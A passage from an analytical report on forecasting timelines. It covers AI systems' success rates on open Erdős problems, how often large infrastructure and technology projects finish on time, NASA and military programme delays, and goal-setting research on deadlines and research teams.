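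| AI system | Open problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 hard Erdős problems | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 hard Erdős problems | 5 | 7% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |

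These shares are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI accepted only proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and writing a proof in Lean can be a huge job. The proof that settled Erdős's unit distance problem in May took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The 3% is therefore probably too low as a measure of what Astra could prove.

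All these shares are far below the 32% of the most-discussed problems that were resolved in six months. Those problems attracted many attempts from several companies, while each row of the table covers the work of one system. A forecast about one famous problem should account for the combined effort, but a forecast of how a given model will do on a typical hard problem should start from a figure below 10%.

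### What the old rate assumed

Hisano and Sornette tried to measure how long a population of mathematicians of constant size, technology and "mental prowess" would take to prove conjectures. The 1% figure therefore depended on the people working on the conjectures as well as on the conjectures themselves. The solvers changed in 2026.

Forecasters needed a separate estimate of the chance that a much faster solver would appear. A list of 10,000 conjectures that people had solved by hand would have pinned down the old rate more precisely, but a forecast for late 2026 based on it would have been just as wrong. Suppose someone had put the chance of a faster solver at 10% for a coming four-year period, with a solution rate of 0.77 per year if it appeared and 0.01 per year otherwise. The chance of solving a given problem in that period would then have been 0.9 × 3.9% + 0.1 × 95%, or 13%, and nearly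 three quarters of that comes from the case where the faster solver appears.

The mathematicians who used to solve these problems are also changing what they do. Noga Alon, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped because "there is no point anymore". Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI on the day he received the Fields Medal. People with much less training have joined in. Liam Price, who dropped out of college, routinely asked one chatbot for a proof and a fresh one to check it, and has now co-authored a paper with Tao that settles an Erdős problem. The old 1% is not a safe minimum for the problems AI cannot solve, because fewer specialists may be working on them.

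### Whether the new rate can last

Easier problems tend to be resolved first, but the constant-rate formula gives every open problem the same chance of being resolved next. At a constant rate of 0.77 per year, only about 5% of famous problems would remain open after four years.

Epoch AI's repeated attempts suggest that problems differ greatly in difficulty for any one model. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the 68 hard Erdős problems in all six attempts at it, and another in all four. It solved three more in some attempts but not others. It tried most of the remaining problems two to five times each, and all 172 of those attempts failed. If all 68 problems had been equally hard, the successes would have been spread much more evenly. More attempts by the same model would probably solve a few more problems, but very few after that.

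Tao (2026) is sceptical for similar reasons. He says in *Math 2.0* that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation, and that there is no limit to how hard a problem can be. He adds that good open problems may run short, since anyone can invent new questions but most teach mathematicians nothing.

Several of the most famous problems are still open. Besides P versus NP, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) listed three questions about whole numbers as open in October: the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), the Collatz conjecture and the abc conjecture. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns the rational solutions of certain cubic equations, is also open. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI claimed a proof for almost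 all members of particular families of these equations, but without a version that a computer could check.

The rate could stay high because the models keep getting better. Google DeepMind's success rate on Erdős problems rose about fourfold between January and May 2026, although the two sets of problems were different. As of July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* still said that even AI's most impressive results applied known techniques. If so, any problem that needs new theory would have been out of reach. By October that was less clear. In messages that Aaronson published, Moshkovitz called the central construction in the Unique Games proof "completely new" and "alien craziness".

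Two simple models fit the 32 solutions equally well but give different forecasts. If all 100 problems had the same hazard rate, another 22 of the remaining 68 should be solved by June 2027. If only 40 of the 100 were within reach of the 2026 systems, those systems have already solved four fifths of them, and solving the same share of the remaining eight would add only about six. Six is probably too low, because better systems will bring some of the other 60 within reach. Reaching 22 would require them to do this almost as fast as the easier problems are solved.

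## How often large projects finish on time

Apollo, polio eradication and fusion power are famous partly because of how they turned out, so the share of such projects that met their dates is not a reliable rate for projects in general. A sample of every project with usable records gives a better estimate, and its larger size reduces the effect of chance. One of the four programmes to send people to the Moon or Mars was on time, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81% for the share on time. If 25% of 1,000 independent projects were on time, the interval would be 22% to 28%. But even a large sample is biased if late projects are more or less likely than others to be included.

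Bent Flyvbjerg, who developed reference class forecasting for transport planners, has the largest collection of project data. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, it covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries since 1910, from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants.

### The 8.5% figure and the share on time

In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done* for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner reported that nearly 48% of the projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Gardner (2023), in *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*, gives passenger numbers as an example of a benefit.

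The 8.5% figure leaves out projects that finished on time but over budget, so it is not a base rate for meeting a target date. Since about 52% of projects went over budget, the share that finished on time could be anywhere from 8.5% to about 60%. Better figures come from *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), a study of dams and other projects prepared for a Canadian inquiry into an over-budget dam.

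| Project type | Projects | Share late | Average slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 191 | 93% | 1.65 |
| Rail | 308 | 80% | 1.48 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 80% | 1.42 |
| Oil, gas and coal power | 124 | 76% | 1.36 |
| Bridges | 51 | 74% | 1.23 |
| Roads | 963 | 71% | 1.20 |
| Wind power | 53 | 64% | 1.22 |
| Tunnels | 56 | 50% | 1.22 |
| Solar power | 39 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Power transmission | 50 | 12% | 1.08 |

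Weighted by the number of projects of each type, about 73% finished late and 27% on time. Nearly half the projects are roads, so a different mix of project types would change these percentages.

In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) explain that they include every project with valid and reliable data, some of it from other people's studies, rather than a random sample. They admit that the sample is probably unrepresentative, but think it makes projects look better than they are, because well-run projects keep better records and managers have a reason to withhold bad results. That is plausible, but auditors also look harder at projects in trouble, which could bias the sample the other way. The dam figures also leave out abandoned dams, which makes the share on time look higher.

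### When the clock starts

Flyvbjerg measures delay from the formal decision to build. Choosing an earlier starting point can make the measured delay much longer. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) compared the actual completion dates of 25 road projects with estimates from three stages of planning. The average overrun was 58% measured from the government's broad acceptance of a project, 30% from the earmarking of resources, and 18% from the point when the legislature had approved the money and the project was ready for tender. Eight or nine in ten projects finished late whichever estimate was used.

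The same paper gives an average delay of 38% for 863 roads around the world, with six in ten late. Three years later Flyvbjerg and Budzier reported an average of 20% for 963 roads, with seven in ten late. The average is therefore uncertain even for roads, the type of project with the most data.

### One megaproject in a thousand

In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) estimated that about one in ten megaprojects (projects that typically cost a billion dollars or more) finishes on time, one in ten is on budget and one in ten delivers its benefits. He multiplied these rates to estimate that only about one in a thousand succeeds on all three.

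Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the outcomes are independent, which is unlikely. A good team or an easy site helps with all three, and delays raise costs. If the same tenth of projects achieved all three, the overall success rate would be one in ten instead of one in a thousand.

The later figure of 0.5% is five times the 2014 estimate. It comes from counting projects, so it doesn't assume that finishing on budget, finishing on time and delivering benefits are independent. In the larger database, 48% of projects finished on budget. About 18% of those were also on time, and about 6% of the projects that met both targets delivered their benefits. The database includes projects that cost less than a billion dollars, so the 0.5% is not strictly a correction of the 2014 estimate. But 48% is far from the one in ten that the estimate used for finishing on budget, and 0.5% is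 the better figure to quote.

### Why the average overrun misleads

Overruns have a fat tail, which means that extreme cases are common enough to have a large effect on the average. Across 269 dams, for example, the average cost overrun was 96%, but the median was only 32%. The worst was the Visegrad dam, at 5,142%. Without it, the average would be 77%. The worst tenth of the dams, all at least 207% over budget, account for at least 39 of the 96 percentage points in the average.

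Dams overran their budgets by 96% on average, but about 80% overran by 100% or less. Adding 96% to a dam's budget is therefore closer to a cautious allowance than to an estimate of the likely overrun.

The pattern is even more extreme in computing, where a minority of projects have very large cost overruns. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects, but one project in six overran by an average of 200%. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the rest must have come in about 8% under budget on average. In the public sector, *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that the typical IT project had no cost overrun, while 18% overran by more than a quarter.

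Some fat-tailed distributions have no meaningful average. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of an overrun larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α). If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of a sample tends to keep growing as the sample does. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares 23 project types and finds that only IT has an α of 1 or less.

Delays have a thinner tail than cost overruns, at least for dams. Dams took an average of 42% longer than planned, with a median of 27% and a maximum of 402%, or about five times the planned duration. The outlier IT projects ran almost 70% over schedule on average, much less than they ran over budget. But anyone with a deadline needs to know what share of projects finish within a given time, which can't be worked out from an average.

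### Error, optimism or deception

Overruns have three main explanations. Planners may make mistakes, be sincerely optimistic (the planning fallacy), or deliberately understate costs and durations to win approval.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that error does not explain the overruns. If planners made only unbiased mistakes, about as many projects would finish early as late, and forecasts should improve with experience. But 80% of the dams were late, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier found no improvement in forecasts over 60 years.

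Early and late finishes don't cancel out in the data, but planners may still be estimating honestly. A dam can take five times as long as planned, while the earliest in the sample finished only 29% early. When outcomes are this lopsided, a planner who honestly gives the single most likely completion date will usually give one that is too early.

To tell optimism from deception, we would need to know what planners privately believed. Optimists would give the same date in private as in public, and would be just as wrong about projects that needed nobody's approval. Planners who were lying would have more accurate estimates in private than in public, and the gap would grow when competition for funding was strong.

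Some planners have admitted to the second pattern. One told the transport scholar Martin Wachs that they had repeatedly lowered cost estimates and raised passenger forecasts so that a local politician could win a federal grant. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote another as saying, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that the first budget for a civic project is "really just a down payment".

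Interviews like these show that deception happens, but not how often. Flyvbjerg and Budzier expect it to matter more where political pressure is high, which seems right, but overruns look the same whether or not deception caused them.

### What the critics dispute

*Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) disputes both the data and the conclusion that planners are deluded or dishonest. It favours measuring overruns from the signing of the contract, and attributes them to changes in scope and the complexity of the work. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) argues that the case for the planning fallacy rests on flawed methods.

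Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the right baseline depends on the question. They use the contract date to judge a builder, and the date of the decision to build to judge what politicians knew when they approved a project. This is convincing, and for a publicly announced goal the baseline should be even earlier, at the announcement.

The critics' argument about scope is stronger. If a city adds two stations to a railway halfway through the project, the extra time is not an ordinary forecasting error. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that planners should expect such changes because they happen in project after project. That is true when forecasting the opening date, but the changes do not show that planners were biased about the railway they originally agreed to build.

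Both sides accept that the sample is unrepresentative. According to the reply, 55 of 58 Australian projects in one of Love's own studies went over budget, even when measured from the contract. But some other studies found much smaller overruns. Chapman found that Swedish road projects typically went only 2.7% over budget, and *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites an average of 7.9% from a study by Odeck. Large overruns are not inevitable, then, and deception is probably not universal. However, most of this argument is about money, and a project can stay on budget and still finish late.

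### Whether underestimating difficulty can be useful

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating a project's difficulty can be useful. He said people underestimate both how hard a project will be and how creative they will be when they run into trouble. If the two errors are about equal, people start worthwhile projects that an accurate forecast would have stopped. He called this the Hiding Hand.

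Flyvbjerg objects that Hirschman studied only about 11 projects and admitted that he chose to emphasize unexpected successes. In larger samples, errors in forecasting costs and benefits tend to compound. On average, rail projects cost 44.7% more and attracted 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. Underestimates also distort the choice between projects, because the one with the most unrealistic plan looks best on paper.

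This is strong evidence against the Hiding Hand as a general rule. It does not rule out that some valuable projects would never have started with an honest estimate, because averages over completed projects cannot show which ones would otherwise have gone unbuilt. The Sydney Opera House went 1,400% over budget, and few Australians now wish it had not been built. Flyvbjerg replies that the scandal ended the career of its architect, Jørn Utzon, as a designer of major buildings. In any case, Hirschman was defending the value of such projects and did not claim that their target dates were reliable.

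### An independent count

The Victorian Government's *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021), compiled by Boston Consulting Group, covers 379 completed transport projects, hospitals, schools and prisons in 14 countries. About 30% were late, including 26% of road projects and 41% of rail projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's figures for late road and rail projects are higher, at 71% and 80%.

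The review measures from the first public commitment, which should have made delays look worse. But it counts a project as late only if it finished more than six months after its target date, so a five-year project could run 10% over schedule and still count as on time. This grace period probably explains part of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, since the average overrun for transport projects was also only 12%.

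Missing data could explain some of the rest. The researchers had schedule results for only 325 of the 566 completed projects they identified in the 14 countries. The true share of late projects could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the others were late, to 60%, if all of them were. So most large projects are late on a strict count, but that may not be true if a six-month delay is acceptable.

### What happened where planners used the outside view

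Reference class forecasting has a fairly good record for budgets. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that Britain, which uses the method, beat its target probability of finishing projects within budget by 12%, while the United States fell short by 17%. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

If planners aim for an 80% chance of staying within budget and succeed much more often, their forecasts are inaccurate because their allowances are too large. A British transport official said in 2012 that the allowances had become too high compared with actual results. By contrast, Ove Arup used past rail projects to recommend adding 57% to the base cost of Edinburgh's tram line, but the line finished 110% over its announced cost, according to the Victorian review. One such overrun is consistent with a forecast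 that allowed a one-in-five chance of going over budget.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the method on 18 Hong Kong road projects by forecasting each one's cost from the others. The allowance meant to be enough 50% of the time was enough for 9 projects, and the one meant to be enough 80% of the time was enough for 14, or 78%. This shows that the figures were consistent with one another, but not that they would work for future roads.

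The Hong Kong study recommends adding 26% to the earliest schedule estimates for an even chance of finishing on time, and 75% for an 80% chance. With the larger addition, a road that planners expect to finish in four years would get a date seven years away. The study did not report the same leave-one-out test for dates. Padding can also delay projects if managers use up whatever time they have.

### How far these rates apply

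Most of the projects in these samples use technology that already works, and engineers had built thousands of roads, dams and railways before these ones. Solar farms, which repeat the same small unit many times, finished on time in 78% of cases. Nuclear plants did so in only 7%, although engineers had been building them for decades. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) warns that reference class forecasting does not apply when a nuclear design is radically different from earlier ones. A forecaster who uses the 27% for a machine that nobody has built before, such as ITER, assumes that the machine will work and that only its construction can run late.

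## Schedule slippage in projects that depend on new technology

Projects that depend on new technology usually finish late, but their average delays are not much worse than those of large construction projects. In studies of American weapons and spacecraft, the average slippage ratio ranges from about 1.1, for spacecraft whose technology was nearly ready at the start, to about 1.8, for those whose technology had only worked in a laboratory. Dams averaged 1.42 in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data, and nuclear plants 1.65. New technology affects costs and the length of the worst delays more than it affects the average delay. It probably also makes a project more likely to be abandoned, and most of these studies leave out abandoned projects.

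### American weapons of the 1950s

Marshall and Meckling's RAND paper *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962), first circulated in 1959, compared early estimates for American military aircraft and missiles with what happened. All ten systems for which they had dates entered service late, by two years on average. They took between 1.1 and 2.5 times as long as estimated, with a mean of 1.5. In the worst case, a weapon that planners expected in a little over three years took more than eight.

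These figures probably understate the delays, because Marshall and Meckling chose the dates that made the errors as small as reasonably possible. Budget cuts don't explain the delays, since none of the ten programmes had to spend less than planned.

The economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer reported a similar result in their 1962 book *The Weapons Acquisition Process*. The 12 weapons programmes they studied took an average of 1.36 times as long as predicted and cost 3.2 times as much. Both studies looked at American weapons from about the same period, so their results are not fully independent.

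Marshall and Meckling wrote that estimated dates were more accurate for less ambitious projects, but they gave figures only for production costs. Technical experts rated the advance sought in each of 22 programmes as small, medium or large. Two analysts separately adjusted the costs for inflation and for changes in the number of weapons ordered. The latest cost estimate averaged 1.3 to 1.4 times the earliest for small advances, 1.7 to 1.8 times for medium ones, and 3.4 to 5.0 times for large ones.

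Knowing which programmes had gone badly may have influenced the experts' ratings, but the pattern also appears without those ratings. Costs grew by a factor of 1.2 for cargo and tanker aircraft, which mostly reused existing engines and equipment, and by 4.1 to 6.4 for missiles, which needed new guidance and propulsion.

When a weapons programme ran into trouble, its managers usually let the date slip or the cost rise before accepting a worse weapon, because the military penalised poor performance more heavily than lateness. The Human Genome Project's leaders instead relaxed their goal by exempting the regions that their machines could not read.

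Marshall and Meckling studied weapons based on already tested ideas or components, and excluded basic research and inventions such as the first jet engine and the transistor. Their average of 1.5 therefore applies to turning a working idea into a usable product, and is little help in estimating how long it takes to find the idea.

### The first plants to use a new process

*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) covers 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America, most of which used some new technology. It measures costs and output instead of delays, so it provides only indirect evidence about meeting target dates.

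Across 106 cost estimates from 40 of the plants, the ratio of estimated to actual cost had a correlation of −0.53 with the share of the plant's cost that went on commercially unproven technology. That share alone explained about 28% of the variation in the ratio, while a model that also included the plant's complexity, early trouble with impurities and the amount of planning behind each estimate explained 83%. In this model, an estimate that would have covered 90% of the cost of a conventional plant would cover only about 75% if half the plant's cost went on unproven technology.

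Inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and other unexpected outside events accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall, although many people in the industry blamed such events for the overruns.

New technology also affected how well the plants worked. Of the 43 plants with production records, 22 were still producing less than 85% of their design capacity in the second six months after start-up, and about ten were producing less than half. The strongest single predictor of output was the share of the equations for heat and material flows that engineers had based on data from earlier plants instead of theory, with a correlation of 0.76.

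A plant can therefore open on schedule without delivering what the company promised. The firms in the study had planned about three and a half months for start-up. *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* (1981), on steel casting, reports that plants with new processes often took six years to go from their first good product to regular full production.

### Technology readiness levels

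Engineers need a way to say how new a technology is before they can relate novelty to delay. NASA introduced a scale for this in the 1980s, and the US military later adopted it. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, describes it as a way to compare the maturity of different kinds of technology. The scale has nine levels:

| Level | What engineers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | observed the basic principles |
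| 2 | worked out a possible application |
| 3 | shown by analysis and experiment that the key function works |
| 4 | made a component work in a laboratory |
| 5 | made a component work in realistic conditions |
| 6 | made a prototype of the system work in realistic conditions |
| 7 | made a prototype work in space |
| 8 | finished the real system and passed its flight tests |
| 9 | used the system successfully on a mission |

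Technology readiness levels rank stages of development in order, but the steps between them are unequal and differ between technologies, as Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*. Going from level 4 to level 5 might take a year for a camera and a decade for an engine.

### Delays by readiness in 28 NASA programmes

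*Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) uses data on the planned duration, actual duration and starting readiness of 28 NASA programmes. The study averaged the readiness of each programme's components, giving more weight to expensive ones. It rounded the result down, so that 4.62 counted as level 4, because the least mature parts tend to delay the rest.

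The average delay fell steadily as readiness rose. The table applies the results to a plan that is supposed to take five years:

| Level at start | Average slippage ratio | Average duration of a five-year plan | Time needed for an 80% chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.78 | 8.9 years | 11.6 years |
| 5 | 1.57 | 7.9 years | 8.8 years |
| 6 | 1.20 | 6.0 years | 7.1 years |
| 7 | 1.19 | 6.0 years | 6.2 years |
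| 8 | 1.07 | 5.4 years | 5.7 years |

The last column uses the method Dubos and colleagues propose for setting a safety margin. They fitted one curve to the average delays and another to the longest ones, then assumed that delays at each level follow a normal distribution. The assumption is convenient, but the sample was too small to test it.

The spread also narrows as readiness rises. On the fitted curve, the worst programmes took about 3.1 times as long as planned when they started at level 4, compared with 1.2 times at level 8. But at every level at least one programme finished almost exactly on schedule. Dubos and colleagues suspect that the punctual programmes at levels 4 and 5 had generous margins in their original plans.

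The curve for average delays explains 94% of the variation among the five averages, but it would predict the delay of any one programme much less well. There were only about six programmes at each level. *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011) re-examined the same 28 programmes, so it is not a test on new data. Programmes that start with immature technology may also be more complex in other ways, which could cause some of the delay.

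We also can't extend the curve to the bottom of the scale, because no programme in the sample started below level 4, and at level 1 nobody knows whether the technology will work at all. The extended curve would give a slippage ratio of 5.7 at level 1, so a five-year plan would take almost 29 years.

### NASA's projects in 2026

According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), the congressional audit office's yearly review, NASA had 36 major projects, each expected to cost more than $250 million. Eighteen were in development and had official schedules, and nearly all the rest were at an earlier stage. The 18 had slipped by a total of 14 years, an average of about nine months each. Only two slipped during the previous year, by a month each, and one launched three months early.

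The Orion capsule, a quiet supersonic aircraft, and a radar satellite that NASA built with India accounted for about nine and a half of the 14 years of delay. The other 15 projects were less than four months late on average. Cost overruns are just as concentrated. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reports that three of 53 projects since 2009 accounted for almost half of the total overrun.

These delays look small partly because NASA doesn't set a project's official schedule until the end of preliminary design, by which time the project should have finished developing its technology. Much of the delay from immature technology therefore happens before the official schedule exists. GAO counts Orion as three years late, but it first carried a crew 12 years after the deadline President Bush set for it in 2004.

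Waiting for technology to mature probably makes official schedules more reliable. GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* reports that in 2024 nine of the 11 projects with critical new technologies had brought them to technology readiness level 6 by the preliminary design review. Research Professional News' *Cost overruns and delays reach worst levels in more than a decade* describes an earlier GAO count in which 21 projects were delayed by a total of 28 years, an average of 16 months each. The average is now nine months, although some of the improvement comes from very late projects leaving the list once they launch.

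### The James Webb Space Telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope launched more than seven years behind its official schedule, even though its new technologies had already matured when NASA set that schedule. Its 6.5-metre mirror and tennis-court-sized sunshield had to fold up inside a rocket and open in space. The telescope would operate about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it.

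In the late 1990s NASA hoped to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2007. By April 2007 the telescope was still years from launch, but reviewers had accepted all ten of its new technologies as mature, at about technology readiness level 6. In 2009 NASA set an official launch date of June 2014 and a cost of about $5 billion.

An independent panel concluded in 2010 that poor budgeting and management, not technical failure, had caused the James Webb Space Telescope's growing delays and costs. The following year, NASA set a new schedule and budget, with a launch in October 2018 and a cost of $8.8 billion. The project missed that date too. Technicians had damaged thruster valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent, and fasteners came off the sunshield's cover during a test. Another review estimated in 2018 that human errors had delayed the project by about a year and a half.

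The telescope launched on 25 December 2021 and has worked extremely well. Its slippage ratio is about 2.4 measured from the start of 2009 and 1.4 measured from the 2011 schedule. It would have launched in mid-2015 if it had slipped by the average for NASA programmes that started at level 6, and even the 80% margin would have run out in 2016.

Technology readiness levels left out much of the James Webb Space Telescope's schedule risk because engineers assess each technology separately. Webb's builders also had to make the parts work together and test them in sequence. A torn sunshield or loose fastener can be fixed without a scientific breakthrough, but it can delay every later test.

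### Weapons programmes in 2026

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the US military's most expensive programmes. The major ones take more than 12 years on average from their start to a first usable capability. This average measures total duration rather than delay, so we cannot turn it into a slippage ratio. The average is likely to rise. GAO doubts that several programmes' delivery dates are realistic, because they have postponed tests and other interim steps without changing those dates.

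In 2018 programmes began using a faster route, which allows five years to build a prototype or put a new system into service. By 2025, 40 programmes had joined it, and 18 of them (45%) had started with several immature technologies. GAO found that nine such programmes had made limited progress in maturing their technologies, and that some programmes were finishing the route without anything soldiers could use.

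GAO recommended that programmes on this route either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Defense Department agreed. This should make the five-year dates more reliable, but new weapons may not arrive any sooner, because some of the uncertain work would happen before the five years begin.

### Counting the projects that never finish

Most of these studies need a completion date or a final result, so they leave out projects that never got that far. The ten weapons in Marshall and Meckling's schedule data all entered service, Dubos and colleagues' programmes all had a final duration, and Merrow and colleagues studied plants that companies had built. The studies also leave out proposals that sponsors turned down because they looked infeasible.

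NASA cancelled, paused or otherwise stopped work on eight of the 36 projects in GAO's 2026 review, or 22%. Four of the eight were in development, and GAO's table lists a delay of zero for each of them for the year. Changes to the Artemis programme were the main reason for stopping three of the four, but those three were also having trouble meeting their schedules. If managers tend to stop projects that are running late, the remaining projects will look more punctual than projects as a whole.

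The military has been ending long programmes too. During GAO's review, three were cancelled or close to it:

- The Army ended the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, after more than seven years.
- The Navy cut its Constellation class of frigates from 20 ships to two after five years, and the two are under review.
- The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

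GAO attributes all three to development problems that had greatly extended the schedules. A programme can also run for years without delivering anything. GAO reported in June 2026 that the Army had tried three times in eight years to develop an augmented-reality headset for soldiers and still had none ready for combat.

Three programmes out of 104 is about 3% in a year. If that rate continued for the 12 years an average programme takes to deliver, about 30% would end before delivering. One year's count is a weak basis for such an estimate, though.

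Drug development has much better records of failure, because companies have to take each drug through the same phases. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, published success rates for 2011 to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*. The last column below multiplies the rates for the remaining phases:

| Phase | Chance of passing it | Chance of approval for a drug entering it |
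|---|---|---|
| I (mainly safety) | 52% | 8% |
| II (first evidence that it works) | 29% | 15% |
| III (large trials) | 58% | 52% |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 91% |

The successful drugs took 10.5 years on average. The economists Wong, Siah and Lo, who followed drugs from 2000 to 2015 with a different method, put the overall success rate higher, at 14%. If half of the approved drugs had met their original target dates, the base rate would be 50% among approved drugs but only 4% among all drugs that entered trials. Companies drop some drugs for commercial rather than scientific reasons, but either way, patients waiting for a treatment by a certain date would not get it.

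A company can improve its odds by testing several drugs. With an 8% success rate, nine independent candidates give it about an even chance of at least one approval. The chance is lower if all nine rely on the same theory of the disease, because they could all fail for the same reason.

Technology programmes have no comparable success rates for each readiness level, but an example can show how the risk of delay combines with the risk of never finishing. Suppose planners start a project at level 4 that is planned to take five years, and announce a date 11.6 years away. That gives them an 80% chance of being on time if the project finishes. If 30% of such projects never finish, the overall chance is 0.7 × 80%, or 56%. A later date would raise this chance, but not above 70%.

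## What deadlines and stretch goals do to research teams

Sponsors often announce an early date because they expect it to make people work faster. The records in the previous sections can't be used to test this, because nobody ran the same project twice with different dates. Psychologists have made this kind of comparison with smaller tasks, mostly using students. Their experiments suggest that a hard target helps people who already know how to do the work. When people still have to find a method, the same target often has no effect and sometimes makes them do worse.

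### Why hard targets usually help

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham based their theory of goal-setting on experiments that give one group a specific, difficult target, such as solving 20 puzzles in ten minutes, and ask another group to do its best. The group with the target usually achieves more. Mento, Steel and Karren cite an early review in which 96% of studies supported this result, though journals' preference for positive findings probably inflates that share.

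In Locke and Latham's 2002 summary of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, people with hard targets outperformed those told to do their best by an average of 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. At 0.6 standard deviations, the median person with a hard target would do better than about 73% of those told to do their best.

Targets work mainly by focusing people's attention and making them try harder and for longer. They therefore work only if people are committed to the target, get feedback on their progress, and are able to reach it. Wood, Mento and Locke's 1987 meta-analysis of 125 studies found that targets improved performance by roughly 0.7 standard deviations on simple tasks but only about 0.5 on complex ones, which included scientific and engineering work.

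A goal's effect on a research team also depends on whether it is set for the group or for each member. Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends (2011), in *The effect of goal setting on group performance*, found that groups with specific, difficult goals outperformed groups with vague ones by 0.80 standard deviations, and that task complexity made no clear difference. But where members relied on one another's work, giving each person the goal of maximising their own results lowered the group's performance by 1.75 standard deviations. Only six comparisons support the last figure, so its exact size is doubtful.

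### When people still have to find a method

In 1989 the psychologists Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman gave US Air Force trainees a simulated air traffic control task. Trainees given a hard target while still learning did worse than those who were just doing their best. Kanfer and Ackerman argued that beginners need their full attention to work out how to do the task, and that a target diverts some of it.

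Latham and others then compared outcome goals, which specify a result, such as a golf score of 70, with learning goals, which specify something to find out or master, such as when to use each club. Winters and Latham (1996), in *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, gave 114 business students either a simple or a complex scheduling task. On the simple task, students with an outcome goal did better than those told to do their best. On the complex task, those told to do their best did better than those with an outcome goal, and students with a learning goal did better than both. Seijts and Latham (2001), in *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals*, repeated the complex case with 96 participants and got the same order.

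The fullest test is by Seijts, Latham and colleagues (2004), in *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation*. They had 170 final-year business students each run a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, with each round standing for a year. Every company began with 7% of the market. After the eighth year the simulated government deregulated the industry, and the strategies that had worked until then became much less effective. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three goals:

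| Goal | Students | Average final market share | Students who reached 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and use at least six strategies | 50 | 11.1% | 8 (16%) |
| Do your best | 59 | 7.5% | 6 (10%) |
| Reach a 21% market share | 61 | 6.4% | 1 (2%) |

The students with the 21% target were the least likely to reach it. Their average share was not significantly below that of students told to do their best, so this experiment shows only that the outcome goal did not help. The learning goal's advantage was statistically significant. Students with that goal also spent about 12 minutes longer on the simulation than those with the outcome goal, and asked for more information about the market.

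The learning goal may have worked partly as a hint. Students who were asked to find six strategies could infer that at least six existed, and the researchers knew from earlier players that finding six was difficult but possible. A laboratory director who asks for six promising approaches to an unsolved problem does not know whether six can be found.

Learning goals may also suit individuals better than teams. In *Goal setting in teams*, teams with specific learning goals coordinated less and performed worse on a complex task than teams told simply to learn as much as they could. *Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) nevertheless recommends a specific learning goal whenever people mainly need new knowledge rather than more effort. In research, such a goal could be to test five explanations of a result by a set date, rather than to solve the problem by then. A manager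 can check whether a team has met this goal, but meeting it does not guarantee a solution.

### Stretch goals

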